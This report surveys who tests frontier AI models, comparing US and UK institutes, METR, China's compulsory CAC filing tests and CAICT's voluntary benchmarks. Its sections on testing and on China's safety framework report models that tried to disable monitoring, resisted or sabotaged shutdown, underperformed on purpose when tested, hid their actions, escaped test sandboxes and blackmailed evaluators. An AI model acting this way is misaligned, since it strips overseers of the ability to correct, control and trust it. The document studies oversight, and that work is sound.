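# State testing institutes and independent auditors for frontier AI models

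## What testing a frontier model means and who can do it

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable in existence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets the cutoff at one year behind the state of the art, so models leave the class as newer ones overtake them. Developers test these models before release for dangerous abilities, such as helping with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and for dangerous conduct, such as deceiving the people in charge of them. Outsiders also test these models. Britain and the United States launched government testing institutes in November 2023, China makes developers pass tests before they open a service to the public, and a handful of companies and nonprofits examine models with the developers' permission.

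A developer knows its own model best and has the strongest motive to find it safe. Brundage and colleagues, several of whom work for organisations that carry out outside assessments, add that a close-knit team tends to stop noticing its own assumptions. In *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum set out the industry's position that outsiders bring fresh methods and scarce expertise but can only complement internal testing, not replace it. Even so, Huo (2026) reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI were both expanding their work with outside testers, amid doubts about the science of testing and the testers' independence.

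### Tests of ability and tests of behaviour

An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. One test of ability is the hacking exercise "capture the flag". The tester sets up a computer with a deliberate flaw and hides a short string of text, the flag, behind it. The model gets a command line and a limit on time or attempts. Returning the right string shows that the model has broken in, so nobody has to judge the quality of its answer. The tester repeats this on harder machines and counts the successes. The developer then compares the result with a threshold in its own safety policy. A model that crosses the threshold needs stronger safeguards and a new assessment of the remaining risk.

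The Frontier Model Forum warns that such exercises may measure skill at puzzles more than skill at real attacks. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the tester failed to draw it out. A model that refuses to hack scores zero even if it is able to. Brundage and colleagues therefore want testers to have versions of the model without safeguards, which show what a malicious user could get from it if the safeguards failed.

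To test a model's behaviour, testers give it a goal and an opportunity to misbehave, then watch what it does. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes an early case involving o1, a model OpenAI released in 2024. Testers led o1 to believe that it was being monitored and would be shut down if it pursued its goal. In 5% of cases, it tried to deactivate the monitoring. That rate comes from one contrived scenario, so it does not mean that o1 would sabotage 5% of ordinary tasks. Bommasani and colleagues thought the case probably showed no immediate risk, but they took it as a sign of future trouble for human control.

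Tests of ability and tests of behaviour need different designs. Ability tests should draw out the model's best performance, while behaviour tests should show how it would act if nobody were testing it, which is harder to arrange when the model can recognise a test.

### Evaluations, audits and the people who carry them out

An audit covers more than an evaluation. The auditor uses non-public information to check a developer's safety claims and practices against a standard. An evaluator might report that a model cannot reliably carry out a novel cyberattack. An auditor would also check whether the company released the same model it tested, whether it followed its own rules in deciding to release it, and whether it uses riskier models only inside the company.

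Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much confidence they justify. An audit at the lowest grade is only slightly more than an evaluation. It takes a few weeks and costs very roughly $300,000 to $600,000, and the auditor relies heavily on what the company says. At the next grade, auditors work for months, at a cost of perhaps $1 million or more, and rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves, for example by reproducing the company's own tests. Even then, a company determined to deceive them could hide a training run. When Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026, audits that would rule out most concealment were still very difficult or not yet possible.

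Testers also differ in their relationship to the developer. In first-party testing, the developer's own staff do the work. In second-party testing, the developer hires a contractor and sets the terms. A third party is independent of the developer and reaches its own conclusions. Bommasani and colleagues write that third-party testers are more numerous than any company could hire, come from a wider range of backgrounds, and are free of commercial ties.

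The distinction between a contractor and a third party is unclear in practice. Financial auditors are paid by their clients and still count as outsiders, because professional rules govern their work. A firm that a developer pays to add staff during a busy month of testing is a contractor, whatever it calls itself. Much depends on whether the firm picks its own methods and can publish a conclusion that the client dislikes. Researchers who have no agreement with the developer are the furthest from contractors. They test the public product, which may breach the company's terms of service, and they often do not know whom to tell when they find a flaw. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve systems for reporting flaws in AI and found that only three accepted anonymous reports.

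A third party is any tester separate from the developer, including a ministry's laboratory. From here on, "independent auditor" means an auditor separate from both the developer and the state.

### Five questions to ask of any arrangement

Titles such as "institute" or "independent evaluator" reveal little about how much a finding is worth. Five questions do better:

1. Who chooses the tester?
2. Who pays?
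3. What access does the tester get?
4. Who sees the result?
5. What follows from a bad one?

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) finds that the leading AI companies today largely decide who tests their models, what the testers examine, who pays them and what the public learns. Some of the team work for evaluation organisations and so have a stake in the matter, but Brundage and colleagues describe the situation in much the same way.

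An auditor's independence is most at risk when the company being audited both chooses and pays the auditor. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities. A bank that could not get the top rating from one agency could go to another, and the agencies gave top ratings to securities backed by risky mortgages. Kalkar and colleagues fear the same could happen in AI. Financial auditing partly addresses the problem by treating a client as a threat to independence once it supplies about 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. Brundage and colleagues doubt that AI auditors could stay under such a limit, because there are so few frontier developers.

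Testers also need resources other than money. In a 2025 exercise by the international network of AI safety institutes, Kenyan researchers built test tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated material into Kiswahili. Singapore and Britain led the exercise, and *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no record that Kenya ran any of the models. A tester in that position contributes to an evaluation that it might not be able to repeat alone.

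Access means what the tester may see and use. It ranges from the public product, through early versions and versions without safeguards, to the model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), internal records and interviews with staff. At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators had no more access than an ordinary user. Timing also matters. Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing the final version shortly before release misses dangers that arise earlier, while the company is already using the model internally. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants to be an embedded evaluator, but the point about timing holds regardless.

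In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI, was beginning to receive access close to what Anthropic's own employees have. The following month, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that their access fell short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

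Test results can go only to the developer, to a government, or to the public. When the White House settled the details of its voluntary hacking tests in August 2026, an official did not immediately explain how the government would report the results, according to Rozen (2026) in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*. The framework also remained unpublished, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Publishing a detailed account of how a model breaks into computers would help attackers, but secrecy leaves the public unable to tell a good test from a bad one. Anthropic, by contrast, has committed to having METR publish the results of its risk assessments.

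A mandate is the legal power to demand a test, to obtain access, or to delay or stop a release, and a tester may hold one of these powers without the others. Kalkar and colleagues contrast Illinois, which will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, with California, which will officially recognise qualified verifiers but does not require developers to use one. Elsewhere, developers usually assess themselves. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) covers 136 legal provisions, of which 90 provide for self-assessment and 30 allow assessment by an independent third party, with some offering a choice between the two.

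### Independence has two scales

Independence is a tester's freedom to choose its tests, reach its findings and report them without loss to itself. Adan and colleagues define it as freedom from undue influence by the developer and by whoever supplies the means of testing. Brundage and colleagues likewise want auditors to be free from commercial or political influence. A tester can be free from one of these kinds of influence but not another.

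Whether a tester belongs to the state affects who can put pressure on it. A ministry laboratory may be independent of the company whose model it tests, while a minister sets its budget, appoints its director and can forbid it to publish. A nonprofit with no government ties may still lose access to a company's model at short notice if it offends the company. A state institute without a mandate can face pressure from both sides, because it answers to its government and needs the developer's consent to see anything. How much pressure a tester faces depends on protections such as secure funding, a director whom ministers cannot easily dismiss, or a duty to publish.

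Capture occurs when the pressure succeeds and a tester comes to serve those it tests, or a political master, instead of the public. Commercial capture can happen without a bribe, through the prospect of repeat business, the fear of losing access, or close ties to a company's staff. Kalkar and colleagues cite research on how far evaluators and the staff of frontier companies share friends, career paths and ideas about which risks matter. People who think alike will overlook the same things, regardless of who pays them.

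Political capture works through budgets, appointments and reporting lines. *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by PBS News in November 2026, reported that officials at the American government's testing centre had to start reporting informally to a White House office. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which now appears under the name CAISSI, is an independent division of the Commerce Department. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), from ABC News, added that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. An informal reporting line creates an opportunity for pressure, but it does not prove that anyone has altered a finding.

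### One Chinese word for safety and security

Language complicates comparisons with China because the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". The word appears in the Chinese terms for national security, cybersecurity and AI safety, as DigiChina, a Stanford project, explained in *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025). The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research academy under the industry ministry, published a framework for AI *anquan* in 2018, before the present international field of AI safety had taken shape.

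A Chinese announcement that a model has passed an *anquan* test could thus refer to its resistance to hackers, its refusal to help build a weapon, or its content security, the regulatory term for keeping prohibited and especially politically sensitive material out of a service's output. The test items show which meaning applies. English terms can be ambiguous too. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), but outsiders can learn little from the new name alone about what its staff test.

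The table applies the five questions to five arrangements as they stood in late 2026. "Filing" means registering a generative AI service with China's internet regulator before public launch.

| | Who chooses the tester | Who pays | Access | Who sees the result | What follows a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's filing tests | Company, then the regulator | Company, for its own tests | The working service | The regulator | No public launch |
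| CAICT | Company usually opts in | State academy, at least in part | Mostly the working model | Company; some results public | No legal bar to release |
| CAISI | Government, if the company agrees | US taxpayers | Models before release | Company and government | Company decides |
| UK AISI | Government, if the company agrees | British taxpayers | Models before release | Company and government; some published | Company decides |
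| METR | Company lets it in | Mainly donors | Employee-like at Anthropic | The public, in METR's reports | Company decides, under public scrutiny |

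## China's compulsory testing before a public launch

A company must satisfy the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, before it can open a generative AI service to the public in China. The American and British institutes cannot impose such a condition. The CAC's power comes from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, binding rules that took effect in August 2023.

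*China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built*, by Hogue-Spears, makes the case for this arrangement to corporate compliance officers. (Mythos 5 is an Anthropic model that the American government restricted in June 2026 because of its hacking abilities.) The paper first argues that the process is predictable, because the Chinese government publishes the list of evidence it wants, the company assembles that evidence, and the service opens once it has cleared the review. Baidu launched its chatbot, Ernie Bot, on 31 August 2023, only 16 days after the rules took effect. The American government had no such procedure when Anthropic released Mythos 5 and a sister model, Claude Fable 5. Three days after the launch, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models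 worldwide, and businesses that relied on them lost access overnight. The restrictions lasted 18 days.

Compulsory testing also gives the regulator the evidence before anyone outside the company can use the service. Competitors must be tested too, so no company is at a disadvantage for taking the test, and a developer that dislikes the tester cannot withdraw its model and launch anyway.

For frontier models, the most important claim is that the government can extend its existing pre-launch review. For example, it could require companies to report how well a model can hack in the file they already have to submit. Hogue-Spears suggests three additions: disclosure of advanced cyber and autonomous abilities, stricter checks after a company retrains a model or connects it to new tools, and conditions on who may use it. None would need a new legal theory, but the CAC would need standards that define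 which models trigger the extra review and what evidence their developers must file.

Hogue-Spears concedes that China's pre-launch testing is intrusive and imposes political duties that American companies would refuse. Baidu, a large company, got through quickly in the first month. This shows that a well-prepared applicant need not wait long, but it is weak evidence of how demanding the tests are.

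### From application to launch

Article 17 of the Interim Measures applies to services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities", meaning services that could shape what people think or help them organise, such as public chatbots. Before launching such a service, a company must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the government.

The company must first work out which procedure applies. If it offers its own model to the public, it needs a full filing, which ends with the national CAC. If its product uses a model that someone else has already filed, for example through a programming interface, it only needs to register with the local CAC office. A travel company that adds a filed chatbot to its app would only need to register.

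The company then does the first round of testing itself. It compiles lists of forbidden keywords, writes banks of test questions, runs them through the model, and collects records of where the model's training data came from. The test standard is also intended for third-party evaluation institutions and regulators. A company may bring in outside help, but the standard does not require it to hire such an institution, and the company that provides the service is responsible for meeting the requirements whoever carries out the tests.

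Once it has this evidence, the company applies through its local CAC office, and the national CAC completes the filing with other government departments. Sheehan, a specialist in Chinese AI policy, describes this process in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* as mandatory registration and testing before deployment. Regulators can also inspect a company's training data sources, how its algorithm works and its safety controls. Li Yangchun, an official at the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, said in China National Radio's *Key Points of the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) that companies are meant to assess themselves, third parties to verify the results, and regulators to re-examine some cases and make spot checks.

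After launch, the operator must prominently display the model's name and its filing or registration number. It must also monitor for problems and reassess the service after any important update. The company organises this reassessment in-house.

The number of services that have completed the procedure has grown quickly. Companies had filed 346 by April 2025. The total reached 988 by the end of June 2026, according to *988 Generative AI Services Filed by 30 June* (2026), a report by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. The CAC's *Announcement on Filed Generative AI Services* (2026) reports 1,245 by 31 October, including 133 filed in September and October. Registrations of products built on filed models rose faster, from 68 in May and June to 224 in September and October, bringing the total to 955.

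These figures count services, so they do not show how many frontier models have passed. The CAC's announcement also omits test scores and the number of applications that failed or that companies withdrew, so an outsider cannot tell whether testing stops many unsafe services or lets most of them through. Even with local offices sharing the work, a rate of two a day suggests a routine check of a standard file more than a long study of each model.

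### What the test standard requires

A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, sets out the details of the testing and took effect on 1 November 2025. TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, prepared it with several dozen organisations, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and other companies whose services it covers. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), an English translation of the standard by a Georgetown University research centre, notes that the drafters built on TC260-003, a technical document that TC260 published in February 2024. The translators render *anquan* mostly as "safety", although the Chinese drafters used "security" in their English title.

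The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight concern content that violates "socialist core values", such as incitement to overthrow the socialist system, damage to the national image, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, pornography and false information. Nine concern discrimination, for example by ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health. Five are commercial, including breaches of copyright and trade secrets, and seven concern the rights of other people, including their privacy, reputation and physical or mental health. The remaining two are grossly inaccurate answers and useless answers, and both apply to sensitive uses such as medicine and finance.

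A company must test the model's answers with a bank of at least 2,000 questions that covers all 31 risks. The bank needs at least 50 questions for each of the 17 risks in the political and discrimination groups, and at least 20 for each of the other 14. These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, and the company decides how to distribute the remaining 870 or more. The bank must cover every language the service supports and every kind of output it produces, including images, audio and video. The company must update it at least once a month.

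Testers then draw at least 1,000 questions at random, and people judge the answers. Software also checks answers to at least 1,000 questions, using keywords or a model trained to classify text. In each check, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.

A model could do well on this test by refusing to answer anything difficult, so the standard also tests whether it refuses the right questions. The company writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer, then draws at least 300 from each set. The model must refuse at least 95% of the sampled questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

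The bank of questions that a model should answer must include China's political system, beliefs, history and heroic martyrs, as well as gender, age, occupation and health, so a chatbot that avoids politics altogether would fail. A company with a specialised model, such as one for engineers, may leave irrelevant subjects out of this bank, but it must then add them to the questions that the model should refuse.

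The company must also check its training data. If more than 5% of the material in a sample from a data source is "illegal and unhealthy", the company may not use that source. It must filter data from the remaining sources before training, then test samples of the filtered data.

| Test | Minimum question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers, judged by people | 2,000 | 1,000 | 90% acceptable |
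| Answers, judged by software | 2,000 (same bank) | 1,000 | 90% acceptable |
| Questions to refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions to answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |
| Training data, judged by people | None | 4,000 items for each type of data | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, judged by software | None | 10% of each type of data | 98% acceptable |

A company that fails any one point in a category, apart from two minor optional items, is non-compliant in that category. For example, a model that gives excellent answers still fails the output safety test if it refuses too many ordinary questions.

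Some of the requirements resemble conventional computer security. Companies must audit the code they build on, check the model for backdoors, monitor what users type for signs of attack, and separate the computers that train the model from those that serve the public. Other requirements protect users, such as the rule that the setting to opt out of having their conversations used for training must be no more than about four clicks away.

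The list of risks has no specific entry for help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, or for a model that deceives its supervisors. Testers could treat working attack code as a danger to national security or as content that other laws prohibit, but the company writes the test questions and does not have to include any that request such code.

The standard that sets these numbers is recommended, not compulsory, as the "T" in GB/T indicates. Its main requirements include the 90% pass mark for answers, while the question-bank sizes, sample sizes and refusal rates are in an appendix of reference methods. But TC260 wrote the standard to support filing, and the standard's introduction describes the services it mainly targets in the same words as Article 17. A company that ignored the standard would have to persuade the CAC by some other means that its service was safe, so the recommendation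 probably works much like a rule. CSET's introduction questions how far the authorities could enforce the stricter parts, given the fierce competition in the Chinese industry and how quickly companies replace their models.

### From forbidden content to loss of control

The first tests concentrated on speech because the main purpose of the CAC's rules on generative AI, Sheehan writes, was to keep the technology from upsetting existing controls on online content. In roughly the two years before Sheehan wrote in 2026, the CAC and the bodies under it also turned to other dangers, including psychological harm, cyberattacks that use AI, and the risks of agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by operating software themselves.

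The filing procedure already reflects some of this change. The services filed in September and October 2026 included three that run on users' phones and one designed for humanlike interaction. The 2025 standard has a section on models that run on a user's own device, which must be able to receive security updates and keep safety logs. The CAC thus handled a new kind of service through its existing procedure, as Hogue-Spears would predict. However, a phone assistant is much easier to test than a model capable of serious cyberattacks, because the regulator can still test it mainly by reading what it writes.

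The AI Safety Governance Framework, of which TC260 has issued a new version each September since 2024, is the best guide to official thinking on the more serious dangers. Version 1.0 covered flaws in the technology itself, dangers in its use, and wider effects on society, with loss of human control as an extreme case. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, an analysis of version 2.0, compares the first edition to a declaration and the second, from September 2025, to an instruction manual. Version 2.0 contained more than 30 safety measures for different stages of a system's life, including a way to return to an earlier version of a model, checks for weaknesses in outside tools, and emergency shutdown mechanisms under human authority. It also dealt with the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

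The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that version 2.0 of the framework drew on many of China's leading experts on AI policy, testing and technical standards, and that it acknowledged Alibaba, Huawei and government-linked bodies. Because the contributors were so varied, Carnegie suggested that the framework might become a foundation for later policy. Sheehan has since reported that the framework's catalogue of risks serves as the plan for new batches of technical standards.

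TC260 released *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) on 14 September 2026, under the CAC's guidance, according to *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 Released* (2026) from Xinhua, the state news agency. The framework's preface says that AI has moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks. It calls for vigilance about models that improve themselves, in case people can no longer predict or control the speed and direction of progress. Preventing loss of control is now one of the framework's five governing principles.

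The new version also describes model behaviour that TC260 says challenges the effectiveness of safety testing. To complete a task, a model may acquire computer permissions without authorisation, get around safeguards, deceive its evaluators or hide its real abilities. TC260 cites cases reported in the industry in which models altered or disabled the script that was supposed to shut them down, performed worse on purpose when they recognised that they were in a test, or concealed what they had done. In other reported cases, models broke out of an isolated test environment and into real outside systems to improve their scores.

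TC260 warns that AI allows people with little skill to mount complex cyberattacks through plain-language instructions, and that an agent with a legitimate goal may start an attack on its own. An appendix to its framework sets out how to manage the risks of agents. The framework also notes that a closed model's safeguards are hard for outsiders to audit because its maker designs them alone, while anyone who downloads an open model may be able to remove its safeguards.

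TC260's safety framework is not binding. Hogue-Spears describes version 2.0 as nonbinding guidance, and Geopolitechs says the series sets out risks and countermeasures without creating new law. Readers could miss this because *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), an article in the state-run China Daily, introduced version 3.0 as issued by the Chinese government. A company can pass the standard's content tests without showing that its model would obey a shutdown command, although TC260 warns in the framework that a model might not.

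A new TC260 working group on AI safety and security, WG9, could help close this gap. Sheehan writes that it leads much of the work on standards that follow from the framework, and expects it to become central to how the Chinese authorities deal with frontier risks. Its parent body, the CAC, has a strong political position because it serves as the office of a Communist Party commission chaired by Cai Qi, President Xi Jinping's chief of staff.

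Legislation may bring a wider change. *How to Respond to the Risk of AI Replacing Jobs?* (Zhou, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report, describes plans for the years to 2030 that Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, announced on 3 November 2026. The government will speed up work on a comprehensive AI law and create safety standards and ethical rules covering AI's whole life cycle. It will support "sandboxes" in which companies can try out systems under supervision, with arrangements for limiting any damage. It also intends to encourage developers to disclose risks promptly and to report safety incidents and vulnerabilities voluntarily. Better assessment, consulting and certification services would help companies comply, and could give outside testers more work.

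The reference to the whole life cycle matters most, because such standards could apply to training and internal use as well as to launch. But Wang announced only an intention, and the reported remarks include no date or draft. Caixin's *China to Accelerate Work on Comprehensive AI Legislation* (2026), published the next day, noted that China still had no single national law on AI.

### Models that never reach the gate

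The Interim Measures regulate generative AI services offered to the public in China rather than the underlying models, and they do not cover research or internal tools. A developer can therefore train a powerful model and use it internally, perhaps to build the next one, without filing anything. A service available only abroad also appears to fall outside the rules.

That exclusion matters more as models become more capable. The escapes from test environments that TC260 describes happened during testing, before any public launch. If the same had happened in a Chinese laboratory, the CAC's procedure would have come too late. Apollo Research raises this objection to testing only the final version.

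Hogue-Spears expects the release of downloadable model weights to be the hardest decision for the government, because nobody can recall weights once they are public, and open models are China's most successful way of spreading its technology abroad. The CAC has some control over a Chinese app through its filing number, but none over a copy of the model running in another country.

The rules also require little red-teaming, in which skilled testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The standard requires companies to update their question banks every month and watch for attacks after launch, which is a limited form of red-teaming for content. It does not require regular red-teaming of frontier models for hacking ability, deception or resistance to human control.

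In the China National Radio report, Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology centre acknowledged that compliance testing needed improvement. Wang singled out a lack of regular professional testing for contaminated training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components, and the strength of safety guardrails. The 2025 standard already includes requirements on data filtering and backdoors, so the remark suggests that these requirements have not yet led to routine expert testing of whether companies meet them.

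Defenders can reply that the gaps reflect the order in which the government has tackled the risks, and that it has a record of building on existing rules. In 2025, it added a clause on AI to the Cybersecurity Law instead of passing a separate AI law. The CAC first focused on content and has since widened its concerns considerably. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the same risks that Anthropic's researchers were warning about. The state also has ways to reach unreleased models outside the filing system. In July 2026, the Ministry of Commerce met the Chinese developers Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting foreign access to their most advanced models, including unreleased ones.

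The reply is convincing for models that companies want to offer to the Chinese public. The CAC could ask for a test of hacking ability in the same file as the test of political content, and a company that wanted Chinese customers would have to comply. The reply is much less convincing for models used only inside the company, which a stricter standard for public services would not reach because the company would not have to apply to the regulator. The meetings at the Ministry of Commerce concerned who could use the models, not whether the models were safe. To cover internal use, the government would have to attach duties to an earlier event, such as the start of a large training run or the first use of a model on the company's own systems. It could do this in the law it promised in November.

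## China's ministry institutes and their voluntary safety tests

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) has its own testing bodies, which test models, issue certificates and draft technical standards. They do not decide whether a product launches, so a developer that ignores their tests or does badly in them can still file its service with the CAC. Filing does not require outside tests for hacking or deception, so they are voluntary.

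The busiest of these bodies is CAICT. In 2024, before China had an official counterpart to the British and American institutes, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, searched public sources for Chinese organisations doing similar work. Its paper *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* recommended CAICT as the body to approach about evaluations. CAICT was already running Fangsheng, a platform that tests model outputs for faults such as gender bias and violent content.

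### How CAICT runs a round of tests

CAICT launched its AI Safety Benchmark, a shared bank of test questions and methods, in April 2024. It runs the benchmark through the AI Industry Alliance (AIIA), in which it has a leading role. More than 30 organisations joined the benchmark effort, according to CAICT's *AI Safety Governance Research Report* (2026). The bank holds over a million items covering more than 30 types of risk, grouped under red lines that no answer may cross, data security, and social ethics. Testers also use more than 20 attack methods, such as prompt injection, in which an attacker gives the model instructions that override its developer's.

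ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes the procedure for the first batch of 2026. ChinAI is a newsletter in which Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, translates and comments on Chinese writing about AI. CAICT invited companies to register, scheduled the tests for June and July, and planned to issue certificates and publicise the results. The tests are part of a wider programme in which CAICT assesses ordinary commercial products in much the same way. In another 2026 notice, for example, it asked companies interested in an assessment of AI marketing and customer-service platforms to sign up by 30 June.

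The 2026 batch had five categories:

| Category | Example of a test |
|---|---|
| Safety of the AI itself | Coding models |
| AI platforms | Trustworthiness of platforms for developing large models |
| AI applications | AI functions in smartphones |
| AI used for security | Agents that automate security work |
| AI infrastructure | "AI coding autonomy rate" |

All five count as *anquan*, but they measure different things. A test of a coding model can show whether the model will help an attacker. A test of an agent that automates security work shows whether the agent defends well, and an agent could do well while being easy to misuse.

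Companies have commercial reasons to want a certificate. GMT8 Press' *State Grid Nanrui Ruizhi Security Large Model passed the security large model* (2026), a typical announcement, describes an energy company's cybersecurity model as the first in its industry to gain the "authoritative certification". CAICT had tested the model on more than 20 skills, such as spotting malicious traffic and emails, so the certificate is more evidence of usefulness than of safety. Such announcements favour good results because companies have no reason to advertise bad ones.

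Alliance membership is another attraction. A company that helps to build a benchmark can influence what it measures and learns early what testers will look for. The ministry also writes many of the industry's technical standards, and few large developers would want to miss those discussions. IAPS judged that CAICT probably has a lot of influence over Chinese AI companies through the alliance.

Registration matters less for models whose weights are public, because a tester can download and run them without the developer's help. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, the three companies in CAICT's best-known round of tests, have all released such models.

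### What the tests found

In July 2025, CAICT published safety ratings for 15 models: two from DeepSeek, nine from Alibaba's Qwen family and four from the GLM family made by Zhipu (also called Z.ai). It rated one model as a "controllable" risk, three as low risk, nine as medium and two as high. CAISI has since tested Zhipu's GLM-5.2.

This round tested models that write code. CAICT built the tests by taking fragments of code from real open-source projects, turning them into risky requests, and applying attack methods to produce malicious instructions. The set has more than 15,000 items, covering nine programming languages, 14 kinds of programming task and 13 methods of attack. These tests are much closer to the dangers of frontier models than the question banks that companies write for filing.

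CAICT rated 11 of the 15 models medium or high risk, a poor result for models that programmers already use. But nine of the 15 came from Alibaba, so the spread of ratings reflects that company's range of products as much as the state of the Chinese industry. The ratings also depend on where CAICT sets the boundaries between risk levels.

CAICT also reported on a Chinese reasoning model, meaning one that works through a problem in writing before it answers. The model's rate of harmful output tripled (a 200% increase) under "inducement attacks", which try to coax a model into breaking its rules. The danger depends on the starting rate, because the rate could have tripled from 1% to 3% or from 20% to 60%.

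Reasoning models also make it possible for prohibited material to appear before the final answer, where regulators who check only the answer would miss it. CAICT and Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, jointly tested the largest version of DeepSeek's R1 and found that 6% of its reasoning processes involved sensitive categories, which they called a new type of content security risk. In this test, the ministry's institute was working on the CAC's main concern, prohibited content.

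CAICT has also published less alarming but more regular results on reliability. It found that hallucination rates, which measure how often models present false statements as fact, were above 10% for language models and above 30% for models that also handle images or other media. Its latest published round, in November 2026, tested sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of the truth. *Results of the AI Safety Benchmark 2026 Q3 Sycophancy Test* (2026), published by the Chinese technology news site TMTPost, gives an average rate of 9.4% across 26 models and a maximum of 25.5%.

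Almost none of the models were close to that average. Fourteen gave in to the user more than 10% of the time, 11 did so less than 5% of the time, and only one fell in between. Since so many models stayed under 5%, developers could probably reduce the higher rates.

Ding found that most of CAICT's reported results are anonymised. The July 2025 release listed the companies and the number of models from each, and the joint test named DeepSeek's R1, but the model whose harmful output tripled is described only as a domestic reasoning model released in 2025. CAICT names foreign models more readily. Its 2026 report discusses shutdown resistance in OpenAI's o3 and blackmail by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, though it was repeating results that others had already published with the models named.

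Keeping models anonymous makes it easier for companies to volunteer, but it removes the main penalty available to an institute that cannot block a launch, which is naming the model publicly. A customer who reads that a Chinese model has a serious weakness usually cannot find out which one. Developers rarely supply the missing information. Nine leading Chinese companies had published safety results for 31 of 857 releases by September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026).

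### How the benchmark changed

The first version of the benchmark, in April 2024, included categories that Ding translated as "Appeal for power" and "Inclination for anti-humanity". IAPS translated what looks like the first of these as "appeals for rights". The Chinese words for "power" and "rights" sound identical, but a model that asks for rights raises a different concern from one that seeks power. In either case, the testers seem to have examined what the model wrote, which could show whether it talked about gaining power but not whether an agent with access to a computer would try to gain it.

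Later rounds were narrower. In the last quarter of 2024, CAICT tested seven language models and nine multimodal models against attacks such as prompt injection. The update for the first quarter of 2025, published that May, covered only hallucination. Ding reviewed these rounds in ChinAI's *Abandoned?* and concluded that the benchmark's scope was shrinking. Ding repeated the point in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report*, after reading part of a CAICT report and finding the benchmark mentioned only in connection with hallucination.

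Ding, who had missed the detailed tests of coding models, later withdrew that reading. The correction matters because the coding tests deal with a plausible route to serious harm and took far more work than a factual quiz. It does not show that CAICT had resumed testing for power-seeking, since the rounds on hallucination, coding and sycophancy each tested something else.

CAICT reorganised the benchmark in 2025 under five headings: content, protection, application, scenario and frontier. Tests of dangerous autonomy would fit under the last. A 2026 report by CAICT researchers cites an experiment in which o3 resisted shutdown in seven of 100 trials, and another in which Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 84% of cases when faced with shutdown. The report also lists ways to catch a model that behaves well only when watched. Testers can mislead it about whether it is in a test or in real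 use, hide a test of dangerous abilities inside a routine task, or monitor its written reasoning.

All of these methods came from laboratories and researchers abroad, and CAICT presents them as something for the industry to explore. Its report is therefore better evidence of what Chinese testers understand than of what they routinely measure.

### The industry's safety commitments

The alliance also lets CAICT influence how companies manage risk outside of testing. In December 2024, the alliance published AI safety commitments that CAICT had drafted. Seventeen companies signed at first, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, and CAICT counted 22 signatories in its 2026 report. The commitments cover risk management, transparency, research on frontier safety, and the security of models, data and infrastructure.

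AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a 2025 commentary, notes that the Chinese commitments closely resemble the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which developers from several countries made at a summit in Seoul earlier in 2024. The Chinese version had more domestic signatories. Zhipu had joined the Seoul commitments, but the commentary found that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled them and that compliance elsewhere was patchy.

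In July 2025, 18 companies disclosed 43 examples of what they were doing to meet the Chinese commitments. They described how they organised their safety teams, attacked their own models to find weaknesses, and responded to emergencies. Outsiders can compare these disclosures, but the companies chose and described the examples themselves. CAICT suggests in its report that future testing could help ensure such disclosures are true, in effect admitting that the alliance does not yet have a full system for checking them.

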